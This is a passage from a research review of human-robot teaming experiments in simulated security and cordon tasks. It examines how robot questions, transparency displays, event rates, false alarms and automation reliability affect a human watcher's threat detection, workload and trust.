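| 60 | 13.3% | 8 | 80.9% | 34.3 |

Detection rose from 58% to 81% as the event rate quadrupled with target probability fixed at 13.3%, and it differed reliably between all three event rates. In the simulated cyber-defence watch, where each event took seconds to check, a faster event rate lowered detection. Observers can recognise an armed man at a glance, so even 60 people a minute may be manageable.

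That explains why a faster rate need not hurt, but not why it helped. One possible reason is boredom, since a student who sees a target every 30 seconds may stop paying attention between targets, while one who sees a target every seven or eight seconds has less time to do so. The table gives this some support. Detection was about 80% in both conditions with eight targets a minute, whether the extra targets came from a larger crowd or from a larger share of armed people. But the two conditions with two targets a minute differed by ten points, so the number of targets cannot fully explain the results. Abich and colleagues do not report false alarms, so it is unclear whether students in the busier blocks were more attentive or just readier to click.

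In a later experiment, described in *Impact Of Three Task Demand Factors On Simulated Unmanned System Intelligence, Surveillance, And Reconnaissance Operations*, Abich, Reinerman-Jones and Matthews (2017) again found that people detected more threats as the event rate rose. Participants also reported more engagement along with more workload, as the boredom explanation would predict.

The soldiers did not show this pattern, and they caught far more targets than the students did at the low and moderate rates. These differences are not good evidence that the robot's reports helped, because the soldiers also had military training, could report a target with one click instead of two, and worked in shorter stretches. If they already caught more than 90% of targets at the low rate, their scores also had little room to improve on a busier street.

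Workload ratings rose and fell with the event rate among the students, but not reliably among the soldiers. Ratings are a doubtful guide to detection because the students reported the highest workload in the block where they detected the most threats. Abich's doctoral dissertation based on this line of experiments, *Investigating The Universality And Comprehensive Ability Of Measures To Assess The State Of Workload* (2013), concludes that no existing measure or set of measures captures workload across different tasks, and recommends choosing measures to fit each task.

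The students' other task resembles keeping track of a robot on a map. About 24 icons were scattered over an aerial view, and participants reported whenever one appeared, disappeared or moved. A faster pace did reduce performance on this task. In the 2013 experiment, students noticed 61% of changes at six a minute, 59% at twelve and only 39% at 24. Those students did this task separately from threat detection. In the 2017 experiment, some participants did both at once, and Abich and colleagues found that performance on both tasks fell while workload and distress rose.

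This is better evidence than anything in the soldiers' experiment that a second display makes the watcher miss more targets, because it includes a comparison with threat detection alone. It applies to a display that needs constant monitoring. A robot that sends occasional messages, or reports only when asked, should cause fewer misses, but these experiments did not measure how many fewer.

### A robot that explains itself

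One hope behind research on *transparency* is that a watcher can spend less time on a robot's display if the robot's behaviour is easy to understand. Transparency is how well an interface conveys what an autonomous system intends, why, and what it expects to happen. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model with three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. At the first level, the display shows the robot's current state, goals and plans. The second adds its reasons, including the constraints it has taken into account. The third adds predicted outcomes and how uncertain they are.

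For example, a robot might show at the first level that it is heading for the back door. At the second level, it would add that rubble blocks the front. At the third, it would add that it expects to reach the door in two minutes but may lose radio contact on the way. This transparency could help the guard anticipate trouble, but the extra reading might distract the guard from watching the street.

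The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida tested the model with the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated small ground robot that travels with an infantry squad. In an early experiment, Boyce, Chen and colleagues asked 45 students to follow the robot's icon along a path and answer questions about it (*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, 2015). One group saw only the robot's current status, another also saw the reasons for its behaviour, and a third saw predictions and uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. The researchers kept a camera on the participants in case anyone fell asleep, which suggests that watching a robot that needs no input is monotonous.

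Later versions of the display gave clearer results. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) compared four displays in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*. People trusted the robot more and kept better track of the situation when it predicted outcomes as well as giving plans and reasons. Workload did not differ between the displays.

In those two experiments, the participants' task was to watch the robot. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, gave 60 people a second task, detecting threats in a virtual environment. More transparent displays again improved awareness of the robot and increased trust, with no detectable difference in workload. These results are encouraging, but the students' ratings show that detection can change even when workload does not.

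In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), participants monitored a simulated squad and its robot on a training course while watching the surroundings for targets. Each person saw robots that made mistakes and robots that did not, with more and less transparent displays. Neither transparency nor reliability made a significant difference to target detection, workload or situation awareness.

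The result suggests that a robot can explain more of its reasoning without greatly impairing threat detection, and that its mistakes do not necessarily distract people from the scene. It doesn't show that monitoring a robot has no effect on detection, because every condition included a robot. Wright and colleagues also compared a robot that explained itself with one that explained itself more fully, so they did not test a robot that gave no explanation. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the robot always gave its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome, and the more transparent version added its underlying logic.

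After seeing the robot make a mistake, participants trusted it less and rated its reliability lower, even when it made no more mistakes. Those ratings recovered slowly, but participants remained less confident in their own judgement of the robot. Greater transparency increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

Participants' ratings fell, so they must have noticed at least some of the errors. Errors were easier to notice in the experiment than they would be at a cordon. Evaluating the robot was part of the participants' job, and the simulated soldiers beside it always responded correctly, which made its mistakes stand out. A guard whose robot is alone inside a building cannot make that comparison and has to judge the robot from its own reports of what it is doing.

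## A stationary watcher while the robot searches a building

A guard at a fixed post watches the same building throughout and depends on the robot inside it for news of the search. Lakhmani simulated this arrangement and varied whether the robot only reported or also asked questions. People and vehicles kept appearing while participants answered, unlike in the simulated patrol, where the street scene paused when the robot questioned the soldiers. Lakhmani's experiment could therefore measure how much answering interfered with their watch.

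### Four versions of the same robot

Lakhmani recruited 49 people through the University of Central Florida and analysed 40 of them. Equipment or experimenter errors spoiled six sessions, one person gave incomplete information, and two were outliers. The average age was 21, and few participants knew much about robots. They trained with slides, quizzes and a practice scenario, then completed four scenarios of about six minutes each. Each scenario used a different version of the robot, and the order of the versions varied. Because everyone worked with all four versions, the results can't be explained simply by one group having better watchers than another.

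The versions differed in two ways, one of which was the display. In two versions, three icons showed only the robot's own reasoning. In the other two, three more icons showed what the robot took to be the participant's goal, reason and expected outcome. Lakhmani designed the robot so that these extra icons were never wrong.

The other difference was whether the robot asked questions. Its only question was "What is your current priority?", and participants answered by clicking "information flow" or "robot safety". It asked this while they were identifying events outside, so answering competed directly with keeping watch.

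Each scenario contained 28 events, and the table gives the averages per scenario.

| | Own reasoning, no questions | Own reasoning, questions | Both sets of icons, no questions | Both sets of icons, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct identifications** | 27.30 | 26.28 | 26.58 | 26.70 |
| **Wrong button** | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| **Misses (no click within six seconds)** | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
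| **Median reaction time (seconds)** | 1.88 | 1.86 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| **Workload (0–100)** | 43.7 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 47.3 |

Participants identified about 95% of events correctly overall. They missed an average of 1.15 events per scenario when the robot asked questions and 0.84 when it did not (p = 0.04). This is over a third more misses, but only about one extra miss every three scenarios. The 95% confidence interval implied by the test runs from 0.01 to 0.6 extra misses per scenario, so the true increase could be negligible or about twice the estimate.

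Correct identifications also fell, from 26.94 to 26.49 (p = 0.02). This is largely the same result, because correct identifications, wrong button presses and misses always add up to 28. The drop of 0.45 consists of 0.31 more misses and 0.14 more wrong button presses.

### Were the questions to blame?

Nearly all of the extra misses occurred when the robot displayed only its own reasoning. With that display, the 40 participants together missed 23 events without questions and 50 with them. With both sets of icons, they missed 44 without questions and 42 with them. With questions, wrong button presses rose from 5 to 19 on the first display and fell from 13 to 10 on the second.

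Lakhmani therefore reports that questions reduced correct identifications only when the robot displayed its own reasoning alone. The evidence that the effect of questions depended on the display is borderline. The test gave F(1, 39) = 3.97, or p of about 0.053, just above Lakhmani's threshold of 0.05. For misses, the same test gave p = 0.09.

The table can also be read as showing that only the simplest version of the robot differed from the rest. Participants missed about half an event per scenario when the robot showed three icons and asked no questions, and about one event with each of the other versions. Adding the second set of icons was associated with almost as many extra misses as adding questions. Lakhmani attributes this to the communication demands of the extra icons, which removed the advantage of a robot that asked no questions.

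That does not explain why adding questions to the extra icons did not increase misses further. If each addition took some of the participant's time, the version with both should have produced the most misses. The second set of icons may have made the question easier. It showed the robot's assessment of the participant's goal, which was always right, so participants may have been able to read the answer from the icons instead of working it out. The result may also be due to chance. In three of the four versions, the standard deviation of misses was larger than the average, which means a few participants produced a large share of them.

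### Why a wrong button is not a false alarm

Lakhmani's participants had to report all 28 events, including harmless ones, so pressing the wrong button meant they had noticed an event but put it in the wrong category. The published scores do not count clicks made when nothing had appeared, so the experiment has no false-alarm rate. Without one, nobody can calculate d′ or c.

The count also combines cases where an armed person was mistaken for a harmless one, cases where a harmless person was mistaken for an armed one, and confusions between vehicles, obstacles and intruders. Calculating a hit rate and a false-alarm rate would require knowing how often each button was pressed for harmless people and for dangerous people. The dissertation gives only totals and does not report how many of the 28 events were dangerous.

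Across all four versions, participants faced 4,480 events, missed 159 and chose the wrong button for 47. When they clicked, they were right 99% of the time, so they could evidently tell the categories apart. Their main difficulty was responding within six seconds.

The design also makes it less likely that a stricter criterion for reporting caused the misses. A guard who reports only threats can become reluctant to report a doubtful one, but Lakhmani's participants had to click for harmless people too, so they gained nothing by holding back. Their misses are therefore fairly clear evidence of inattention or delay. Because the events were so easy to classify, however, the experiment cannot show whether a question from the robot would make a guard worse at recognising a concealed weapon.

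### Participants preferred the robot that asked

Participants rated the questioning robot higher than the robot that only reported on three of five scales, each running from 1 to 5. It averaged 3.33 against 3.14 for likeability, 3.91 against 3.67 for intelligence, and 2.87 against 2.67 for animacy, or how alive it seemed. These differences were small but statistically significant, even though performance was worse with the questioning robot.

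A designer would not have noticed the misses from any of the other measures. Questions made no reliable difference to workload, trust or situation awareness. Participants answered about 67% of the situation awareness questions correctly with every version of the robot. They did much better on what was present (about 79%) than on what was likely to happen next (about 43%).

Lakhmani suggests that people may be more willing to answer a robot they like and to go along with one they consider intelligent. This could help a team whose robot needs information. It could also be a risk if the guard is supposed to catch the robot's mistakes, since asking questions does not make a robot more reliable. The experiment did not test whether participants deferred to the robot more.

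### When the robot has the last word

A follow-up study, Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues' *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (2022), used the same kind of cordon, but the robot's question was closer to the guard's own work. The robot watched the road as well as searching the building. Whenever a person entered the area, it judged whether that person was dangerous and whether they were passing through or trying to enter, then asked the participant if it was correct. If the participant answered no, the robot offered three alternatives, one of which was always right.

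The researchers compared two styles of communication. With the "directive" robot, the exchange ended when the participant answered. The "nondirective" robot then said whether it agreed. Fifteen participants worked with the directive robot and 17 with the nondirective one, and each completed one scenario with light traffic and one with heavy traffic. A new person or vehicle appeared about every ten seconds in light traffic and every five seconds in heavy traffic. Each took about ten seconds to cross the scene and stayed in clear view for at least six.

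Participants used separate buttons to report ordinary people, dangerous (armed) people, obstacles and suspicious vehicles. An obstacle was a vehicle that stopped for six seconds, and a suspicious vehicle was a large truck of a specific type and colour.

| | Robot's reply | Correct, light traffic | Correct, heavy traffic | False positives, light traffic | False positives, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
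| **People** | No | 75.0% | 77.3% | 16.0% | 37.7% |
| | Yes | 67.9% | 60.0% | 21.8% | 36.8% |
| **Dangerous people** | No | 92.8% | 86.1% | 23.9% | 38.2% |
| | Yes | 88.2% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 39.7% |
| **Obstacles** | No | 94.4% | 88.8% | 7.8% | 36.5% |
| | Yes | 91.1% | 89.7% | 9.8% | 40.2% |
| **Suspicious vehicles** | No | 85.3% | 82.3% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| | Yes | 88.2% | 84.1% | 66.5% | 61.2% |

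The report's text gives 49.4% for participants in heavy traffic with the robot that replied, but its table gives 60.0%. The figures agree if three of the 17 participants identified nobody and the table leaves out their zeros. The lower figure is the better guide to performance, because leaving out the zeros removes the worst failures.

Wright and colleagues conclude that people performed worse with the robot that replied, particularly when the task was complex and traffic was heavy, but the evidence is weak. Their tests had less than a 30% chance of detecting such differences, so they set aside p-values and counted any difference of at least half a standard deviation as real. This does not make up for the small groups. With 15 and 17 people, an estimated difference of half a standard deviation has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.2, which includes zero. They also treated the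 nine-point gap for dangerous people in heavy traffic as real, although it was 0.44 standard deviations, below their own threshold.

In heavy traffic, participants whose robot replied took 6.0 seconds to identify a dangerous person, compared with 4.0 seconds for those whose robot did not (p = 0.022). By six seconds, the person had usually crossed more than half of the scene. But this was the only one of 24 comparisons between the two groups to reach p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one.

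### Heavy traffic, false positives and sensitivity

Traffic had a clearer effect than style. Averaged over all 32 participants, correct identifications of dangerous people fell from 90% in light traffic to 81% in heavy traffic (p = 0.002). (The report presents these figures as results for the directive robot alone, but they match the average of both groups.) False positives rose from 26% to 39% for dangerous people and from about 9% to 38% for obstacles.

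Unlike the wrong button presses in Lakhmani's study, these false positives appear to be false alarms, because they are reports of a kind of event that was not there. However, Wright and colleagues do not give the denominator for their percentages, which could be false-alarm rates or the share of reports that were wrong.

The meaning of "false positives" greatly affects the estimates of d′ and c. In heavy traffic, participants averaged 81% correct and 39% false positives for dangerous people. If 39% is a false-alarm rate, d′ is about 1.2 and c is −0.3, which describes a poor watcher who reports too readily. If 39% is instead the share of reports that were wrong and, for example, ten armed people and 40 others passed, participants would have made about eight correct reports and five false ones. The false-alarm rate would then be 13%, with a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.1. The report does not give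 the numbers of targets and distractors, so either description could be right.

The figures for suspicious vehicles add to the doubt. Wright and colleagues describe these trucks as the easiest thing to recognise, needing only a glance, yet they drew the most false positives, around 60%. If that is a false-alarm rate, participants reported most of the ordinary vehicles as suspicious. A figure that high would be less surprising if it were the share of reports that were wrong and suspicious trucks were rare.

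Even so, participants' sensitivity appears to have fallen in heavy traffic. If the share of armed people was the same at both traffic levels, which the report does not confirm, participants made more false alarms per harmless event on either reading and also caught fewer armed people. A change of criterion alone would have moved both rates in the same direction.

The robot's questions may have contributed to participants' worse performance on the busier road. It asked one whenever a person appeared, so heavier traffic brought more questions as well as more people to identify. The students who watched a simulated town had no questions to answer, and they caught more threats as the event rate rose. Speed alone is unlikely to explain the worse performance on the road, because both event rates there, about six and 12 a minute, were below the slowest rate in the students' experiment.

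The experiment cannot show how much the robot's questions harmed performance, because the robot asked them in every condition. They might even have helped at times, since a participant asked about a man approaching the door would learn that he was there.

### How well participants answered

Participants got only 64% to 69% of their answers to the robot's questions right, even though they had the scene in front of them and were asked about one particular person. Neither the robot's style nor the traffic affected accuracy. The answers didn't change what happened next in the simulation, so participants had little reason to answer carefully.

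Participants may also have given wrong answers because they were short of time, as Wright and colleagues suggest. They took 3.6 to 4.0 seconds on average to answer. In light traffic, their correct answers took 3.8 seconds and their wrong ones 3.2. The difference was smaller in heavy traffic, and it disappeared among those whose robot replied.

Trust did not depend on style or traffic, averaging between 5.3 and 5.6 on a seven-point scale in all four conditions. A separate test measured how quickly participants associated automation with good or bad words, as an indication of trust they might not report. Participants who showed a more favourable attitude to automation on this test tended to make more false positives when identifying people. The correlation was 0.55 with the robot that did not reply (p = 0.03) and 0.44 with the one that did (p = 0.08). The researchers calculated 72 such correlations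 between identification scores and three personal characteristics, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Workload ratings again did not reflect the task's difficulty. The average was between 51 and 54 out of 100 in every condition, although participants identified fewer armed people in heavy traffic. However, participants whose robot replied had longer blinks, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher mental workload. They suggest that the replies served as feedback and made people feel more competent, which kept them from noticing the extra effort.

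Neither paper reports whether detection changed during a scenario. Both designs were poorly suited to measuring this because Lakhmani and Wright and colleagues repeatedly stopped the simulation to ask situation awareness questions, with six stops per scenario in the Wright experiment. The misses are therefore evidence about how sharing attention with a robot impairs detection, but not about the vigilance decrement.

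### Looking away, switching tasks or moving the mouse

A question from the robot could cause a miss in several ways. The most obvious is *divided visual attention*, because the question appears on a second screen and a person reading it sees little or nothing of the street. Another is *task switching*. The person has to put aside the identification task, think about priorities, and then recall what was happening outside, which takes time even after their eyes have returned to the street.

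Participants in the experiments also used one mouse for both screens, which could delay a response even after they had noticed a target. Someone who noticed an armed man while answering the robot had to finish the answer, move the pointer back and find the right button. A guard who reports by radio would not have this problem, but might have to wait for the channel to be free.

Lakhmani attributes the misses mainly to attention split between the screens. Under multiple resource theory, which the dissertation cites, people process sights and sounds partly through separate channels, so two tasks interfere less if one uses the eyes and the other the ears. Lakhmani therefore thinks spoken answers, or a question placed nearer to the scene, might reduce or eliminate the misses. The experiment did not test either change.

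The timing suggests that looking away for one typical question should delay a response without causing a miss. Lakhmani's participants normally took about 1.9 seconds to identify an event and had six seconds before it counted as a miss. Lakhmani does not report how long they took to answer the robot, but the more complicated questions in the later experiment took about four seconds. If an event appeared just as a participant turned to a question of that length, the participant would look back after four seconds and identify the event 1.9 seconds later, barely in time. A slower answer would cause a miss, and so would a second or two spent getting reoriented.

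Reaction times fit this account. The median, averaged over the two displays, was only 0.04 seconds longer with questions than without, and the difference was not statistically significant. If participants had been dividing their attention throughout the scenario, most of their responses should have slowed. Long delays on a few events would hardly affect the median, and any response delayed beyond six seconds would be counted as a miss and excluded from the reaction times. Lakhmani makes a similar point about delayed responses.

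Other results support different explanations. The second set of icons was associated with more misses even when the robot asked no questions. Reading icons involves looking away but adds no new task, so this result favours divided visual attention as the explanation, although the display had no reliable effect overall. But the soldiers on patrol seemed to catch fewer targets when the robot interrupted them, even though their street scene paused. That drop, if real, came from returning to the task.

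The most likely explanation is that people look away from the scene briefly and then also need time to catch up. Researchers could test this by checking whether misses cluster during questions or just after them. Eye tracking would also help. Wright and colleagues recorded where participants were looking, but they report the number of fixations, blink length and pupil size, not how long people spent on each screen. This matters in practice because a spoken question would leave a guard's eyes and hands free but still give him something else to think about.

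### From a screen to a real building

Everyone in these experiments sat at a desk, and most or all were students. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what the desk setting changes. In the study, 28 people did the same security job, half in real university buildings and half in a copy of those buildings on a computer screen.

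The participants protected two computer servers in different buildings. Small wheeled robots patrolled the server rooms and sent an alert when they detected a "hacker", who needed 30 seconds at the keyboard to take over a server. The participant had to get within a metre of the hacker to stop the attack. The servers also heated up and needed venting, which participants could do from a monitoring room unless the temperature had risen too far. Everyone completed three 15-minute trials. People in the simulation moved at their own measured walking speed.

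In the final trial, the average score for keeping the servers secure was 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 in the simulation (p = 0.34). Trust and situation awareness did not differ significantly either. With 14 people in each group, these results do not prove that the two settings are equivalent. The implied 95% confidence interval for the difference in security score runs from 0.03 in favour of the real buildings to 0.09 in favour of the simulation.

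People in the real buildings and people in the simulation scored similarly but worked differently. Those in the real buildings tended to stay in the monitoring room and watch the screens, leaving when something needed attention. Those in the simulation more often patrolled and tried to anticipate the next attack. The simulation group rated the mental demand higher (p = 0.004), while the real-building group rated the physical demand higher (p < 0.001). Some of the mental demand may have come from the simulation itself, since several participants complained about how slowly they seemed to walk.

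Their attitudes to the robots also differed. In the real buildings, one participant called them "glorified security cameras", and others wanted to see an intruder for themselves before relying on an alert. In the simulation, people more often described the robots as assistants and judged them by the accuracy of their alerts. These differences come from interviews, and the researchers who classified the answers knew which group each person belonged to. If the differences are real, a simulation study could overstate how readily a guard will rely on a robot's alerts.

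In the simulation, people with better situation awareness scored higher on both parts of the job. Dallas and colleagues found no significant relationship in the real buildings and suggest that performance there depended more on how fast people could reach a room. A design that improves performance in a simulator by raising situation awareness might therefore not help on site.

Dallas and colleagues review earlier comparisons of virtual and physical settings, which had mixed results. Horsch and colleagues found no difference in situation awareness between the two settings when the search-and-rescue tasks were identical. Weistroffer and colleagues found that people working beside a robot on an assembly line completed more tasks in the physical setting than in the virtual one.

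Participants in the security job moved between rooms and responded to the robots' alerts, whereas a perimeter guard stays in one place and has to spot threats unaided. The comparison therefore cannot confirm the hit rates from the cordon experiments. It does give a reason for caution about behaviour, because people can reach similar scores in different ways. Lakhmani's participants had little choice in how they worked, because they sat in front of two fixed screens and could not move to a better position, listen for footsteps or choose to ignore the robot until the street was quiet.

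The direction of Lakhmani's main result is more likely to apply to real guards than its size. A real guard also has to look away from the street to answer a question, and will sometimes do so at a bad moment. How often that leads to a miss depends on conditions that the simulator fixed. Every event lasted long enough for a response within six seconds, events came about every 13 seconds, and the second screen stood beside the first. A man who slips through a side door in two seconds leaves no time for a late response. But a guard who sees one armed person in a day will rarely be answering a question when that person appears.

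## When the robot also detects targets

In the cordon experiments, the robot worked mainly inside the building and the participant reported what happened outside. Suppose instead that the robot has a camera on the guard's street and sounds an alarm when it classifies a passer-by as armed. Both the guard and the robot can make mistakes, so how many armed people get through depends on how well each detects them, how the team combines their judgements, and whether the guard watches differently because the robot is there.

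### Three rules for combining two detectors

Suppose a guard working alone catches 80% of armed people and wrongly reports 1% of unarmed people. The robot catches 95% of armed people and also wrongly flags 1% of unarmed people. In one hour, 1,800 people walk past, the pace of the moderate condition in the soldiers' experiment, and one of them is armed. If the guard and the robot make their errors independently, the results are as follows.

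| Who can raise the alarm | Targets missed | False alarms an hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard alone** | 20% | 18 | 4% |
| **Robot alone** | 5% | 18 | 5% |
| **Either one** | 1% | 36 | 3% |
| **Only both together** | 24% | 0.2 | 81% |

If either can raise the alarm, an armed man gets through only when both miss him, which happens 1% of the time (20% of 5%). But there are twice as many false alarms, because a mistake by either one sets off the alarm. If both must agree, the team catches only 76% of armed people (80% of 95%), but it raises a false alarm only once every five or six hours. A guard who simply follows the robot misses 5%, the same as the robot alone.

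The "either" and "both" rules give the team almost the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 4.4 compared with 4.0 for the robot. They differ mainly in criterion (c), which is about −0.1 for "either" and 1.5 for "both". The choice between them therefore depends mostly on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the arithmetic of the "either" rule to argue that even a mediocre AI is worth having as a second check for hazards. If a person catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 60%, only 8% get past both. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which a weak detector may produce in large numbers.

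Many real arrangements follow none of the three rules exactly, because the robot only prompts the guard, who then decides. The team's hit rate is then

0.95p + 0.05q

where p is the share of flagged armed people whom the guard reports, and q is the share of unflagged armed people whom the guard notices unaided. If the guard judges everyone exactly as before, p and q are both 80%, the team catches 80%, and the robot has added nothing. If the prompt raises p to 95%, the team catches about 94%. It reaches the 99% of the "either" rule only if the guard passes on every one of the robot's correct alarms, which in practice may mean passing on nearly all the false ones too.

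### Shared blind spots

The 1% figure assumes that the guard and the robot make errors independently. Some of their errors are independent, or nearly so. A guard's daydreaming doesn't affect whether the robot detects a man, and glare that interferes with a camera may not bother a person. But a pistol hidden under a thick coat is hard for both to detect.

Suppose 4% of armed people hide their weapons so well that neither detector ever catches them. The guard still misses 20% overall and the robot 5%, but together they now miss 4.2% instead of 1%. Adding the guard to the robot therefore reduces misses by only 0.8 percentage points, instead of 4. Nobody could discover this from the separate hit rates, because they are the same as before.

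The guard and the robot can also make the same mistake about a harmless person. For example, both could easily flag a man carrying a long umbrella. In the table, the "both" rule produces few false alarms because the guard and the robot seldom flag the same harmless person. If the guard also flags half of the people whom the robot wrongly flags, the team raises nine false alarms an hour instead of 0.2, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 81% to 8%.

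The method that showed people missing the same faint targets twice would also reveal blind spots that a guard and a robot share. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) describes showing people the same display twice and counting how often they miss the target both times. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people looking for two Ts missed a T both times in 4.8% of displays when both Ts had high contrast, about what chance would produce, and in 17.8% when one had low contrast. Applying the method to a guard and a robot requires a record of which targets each one missed, not only how many.

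People may also overlook a blind spot they share with a robot because they forgive the robot's misses there. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that participants rated an AI lower when it missed people who were easy to see. A robot that misses only well-hidden weapons would presumably keep its guard's trust, even though the guard is least able to catch those misses.

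### Eighteen false alarms for each real one

Only about 5% of the alarms from the robot in the example are real, even though it is accurate by most standards and correctly leaves 99% of unarmed people alone. It flags the other 1% of the 1,799 unarmed people who pass each hour, which produces about 18 false alarms and at most one real one. If one armed person passed in an eight-hour shift instead of every hour, less than 1% of the alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real at one armed person an hour, the robot could flag no more than about one in 1,900 unarmed people.

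A stricter robot raises fewer false alarms but misses more armed people. With the same sensitivity, a robot that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unarmed people would raise about two false alarms an hour, and nearly a third of its alarms would be real. It would catch 81% of armed people instead of 95%. Designers usually prefer the more lenient setting because it finds more targets, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025).

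An alarm that is wrong 19 times out of 20 still provides a lot of information, because it raises the chance that a given passer-by is armed from one in 1,800 to about one in 20. Whether the alarm is worth checking depends on how long the check takes. Murray (1995), in *Human-Machine Interaction With Multiple Autonomous Sensors*, timed six laboratory staff as they located intruders in images from simulated security robots and marked them on a building plan. They took 12.2 seconds on average when the robots moved about and 8.9 seconds when the cameras were fixed.

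Checking the guard's 19 alarms at 12 seconds each would take just under four minutes an hour, which seems manageable. But Murray's intruders were clearly visible, and deciding whether a coat hides a weapon could take much longer. The guard also sees less of the rest of the street during each check.

### Ignoring alarms and ceasing to look

Researchers distinguish two ways in which people depend on an alarm system. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means taking no precautions when it is silent. If a guard stops complying, the robot's prompts no longer help the guard catch targets, so p in the formula above falls towards the guard's unaided detection rate. A guard who relies too heavily on the robot stops searching among unflagged people, so q falls towards zero.

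Too little compliance is known as the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore alarms after many false ones. Huegli and colleagues describe this effect as well established. Too much reliance is called complacency, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research in which operators checked a system less as its failures became rarer. Experience encourages both habits, because a guard who ignores an alarm will be right 19 times out of 20, and one who stops looking between alarms will go 20 hours on average before the robot misses anyone.

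Whether it is worse to ignore the robot's alarms or to rely on them entirely depends on whether the guard or the robot is better at detecting targets. In the example, a guard who ignores every alarm catches 80% of armed people, while one who reports every alarm and never looks otherwise catches 95% but also passes on all the robot's false alarms. If the robot caught only 60%, the second guard would catch 60% and the first would still catch 80%. Advice to trust the robot more or less is therefore useless without knowing its hit rate.

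Earlier experiments disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reviews work by Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and colleagues in which false alarms reduced compliance and misses reduced reliance, largely independently. A later experiment by some of the same researchers found that false alarms reduced both, perhaps because people lost trust in the whole system. The review also cites an estimate from a synthesis of earlier studies that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none.

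### A gunner with an unreliable aid

Chen and Terrence tested both kinds of error on people who had too much to do. Twenty-four students acted as the gunner of an armoured vehicle on simulated 15-minute drives. They had to engage ten hostile soldiers and report ten civilians along the route. At the same time, they looked for targets through a ground robot's camera and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds.

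An automatic aid indicated the direction of hostile soldiers, but never civilians, with a symbol on the screen and a vibration from a belt around the waist. For half of the participants, the aid was prone to false alarms. It gave alerts for all ten hostile soldiers and eight false alerts. For the others, it was prone to misses and gave alerts for only two of the ten soldiers, with no false alerts. The researchers rated both aids 60% reliable, counting the times each was correctly silent as well as its correct alerts.

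Each participant completed three drives, with a different robot duty in each. In one they monitored video from the robot as it drove itself, in another they also inspected still images from it, and in another they steered it with a joystick.

| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile soldiers detected, monitoring video** | 78% | 61% |
| **Hostile soldiers detected, inspecting images** | 55% | 53% |
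| **Hostile soldiers detected, steering the robot** | 64% | 50% |
| **Civilians detected, average of the three** | 36% | 49% |
| **Robot's targets detected, average of the three** | 77% | 76% |

With the aid that was prone to false alarms, participants received an alert for every hostile soldier and still missed about a third of them. Distrust explains only some of these misses, because participants in the researchers' previous experiment detected just over 80% of targets even with perfectly reliable alerts. A busy gunner misses some targets whatever the aid does. With the other aid, which pointed out only two soldiers out of ten, participants caught an average of 5.5, so they must have found at least three or four of the remaining eight by themselves.

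Which aid worked better depended on the participant. Those who rated themselves as good at focusing and switching attention detected more hostile soldiers with the aid that was prone to misses, while those who rated themselves lower detected more with the one prone to false alarms (p of about 0.015 for the interaction). Chen and Terrence infer that the first group relied on their own search, so they ignored many true alerts from the second aid but found targets that the first aid missed. They infer that the other group followed the aids' alerts, which helped when the aid flagged everything but not when it flagged almost nothing. The two groups did not report different levels of trust.

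The formula predicts this pattern for people who comply and rely to different degrees, but the evidence is weak. Each combination of aid and attention group had only about six people. The researchers report the same interaction for civilians as significant, but their test statistic, F(1, 16) = 3.602, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. Every condition included an aid, so the experiment cannot show whether either aid was worse than none.

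An aid can make people miss things even when it makes no errors. In the same series of experiments, participants detected fewer civilians when the aid's alerts were perfectly reliable than when they had no aid. Chen and Terrence suggest that participants with the aid looked at the street less. A guard whose robot detects only firearms might likewise become worse at noticing an abandoned bag.

### Two hours of checking recommendations

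The two-hour drone experiment described earlier also shows how dependence on automation changes during a watch. The software's recommendations on the two surveillance tasks were correct 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64. In the easier task, participants counted green diamonds among other shapes. In the harder one, they checked whether the software had marked the enemy tanks in a photograph but not the friendly ones. Each task had about 60 images, and participants had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change each recommendation.

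More reliable software improved accuracy on both tasks. On the tank task, participants with the unreliable software performed worse than at the start from 45 to 105 minutes into the session, by up to two standard deviations. Those with the reliable software had a brief early dip and then a half-hour decline of up to about one standard deviation. Both groups recovered in the last 15 minutes, possibly because they could see on the map that their aircraft were nearly finished.

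On the tank task, participants confirmed fewer of the software's recommendations as time went on, especially when the software was unreliable. Given its accuracy, they agreed with it too often at first and too rarely by the end. The researchers had expected tired participants to save effort by accepting more recommendations. They suggest that participants came to see judging the software's advice as an extra task and stopped doing it.

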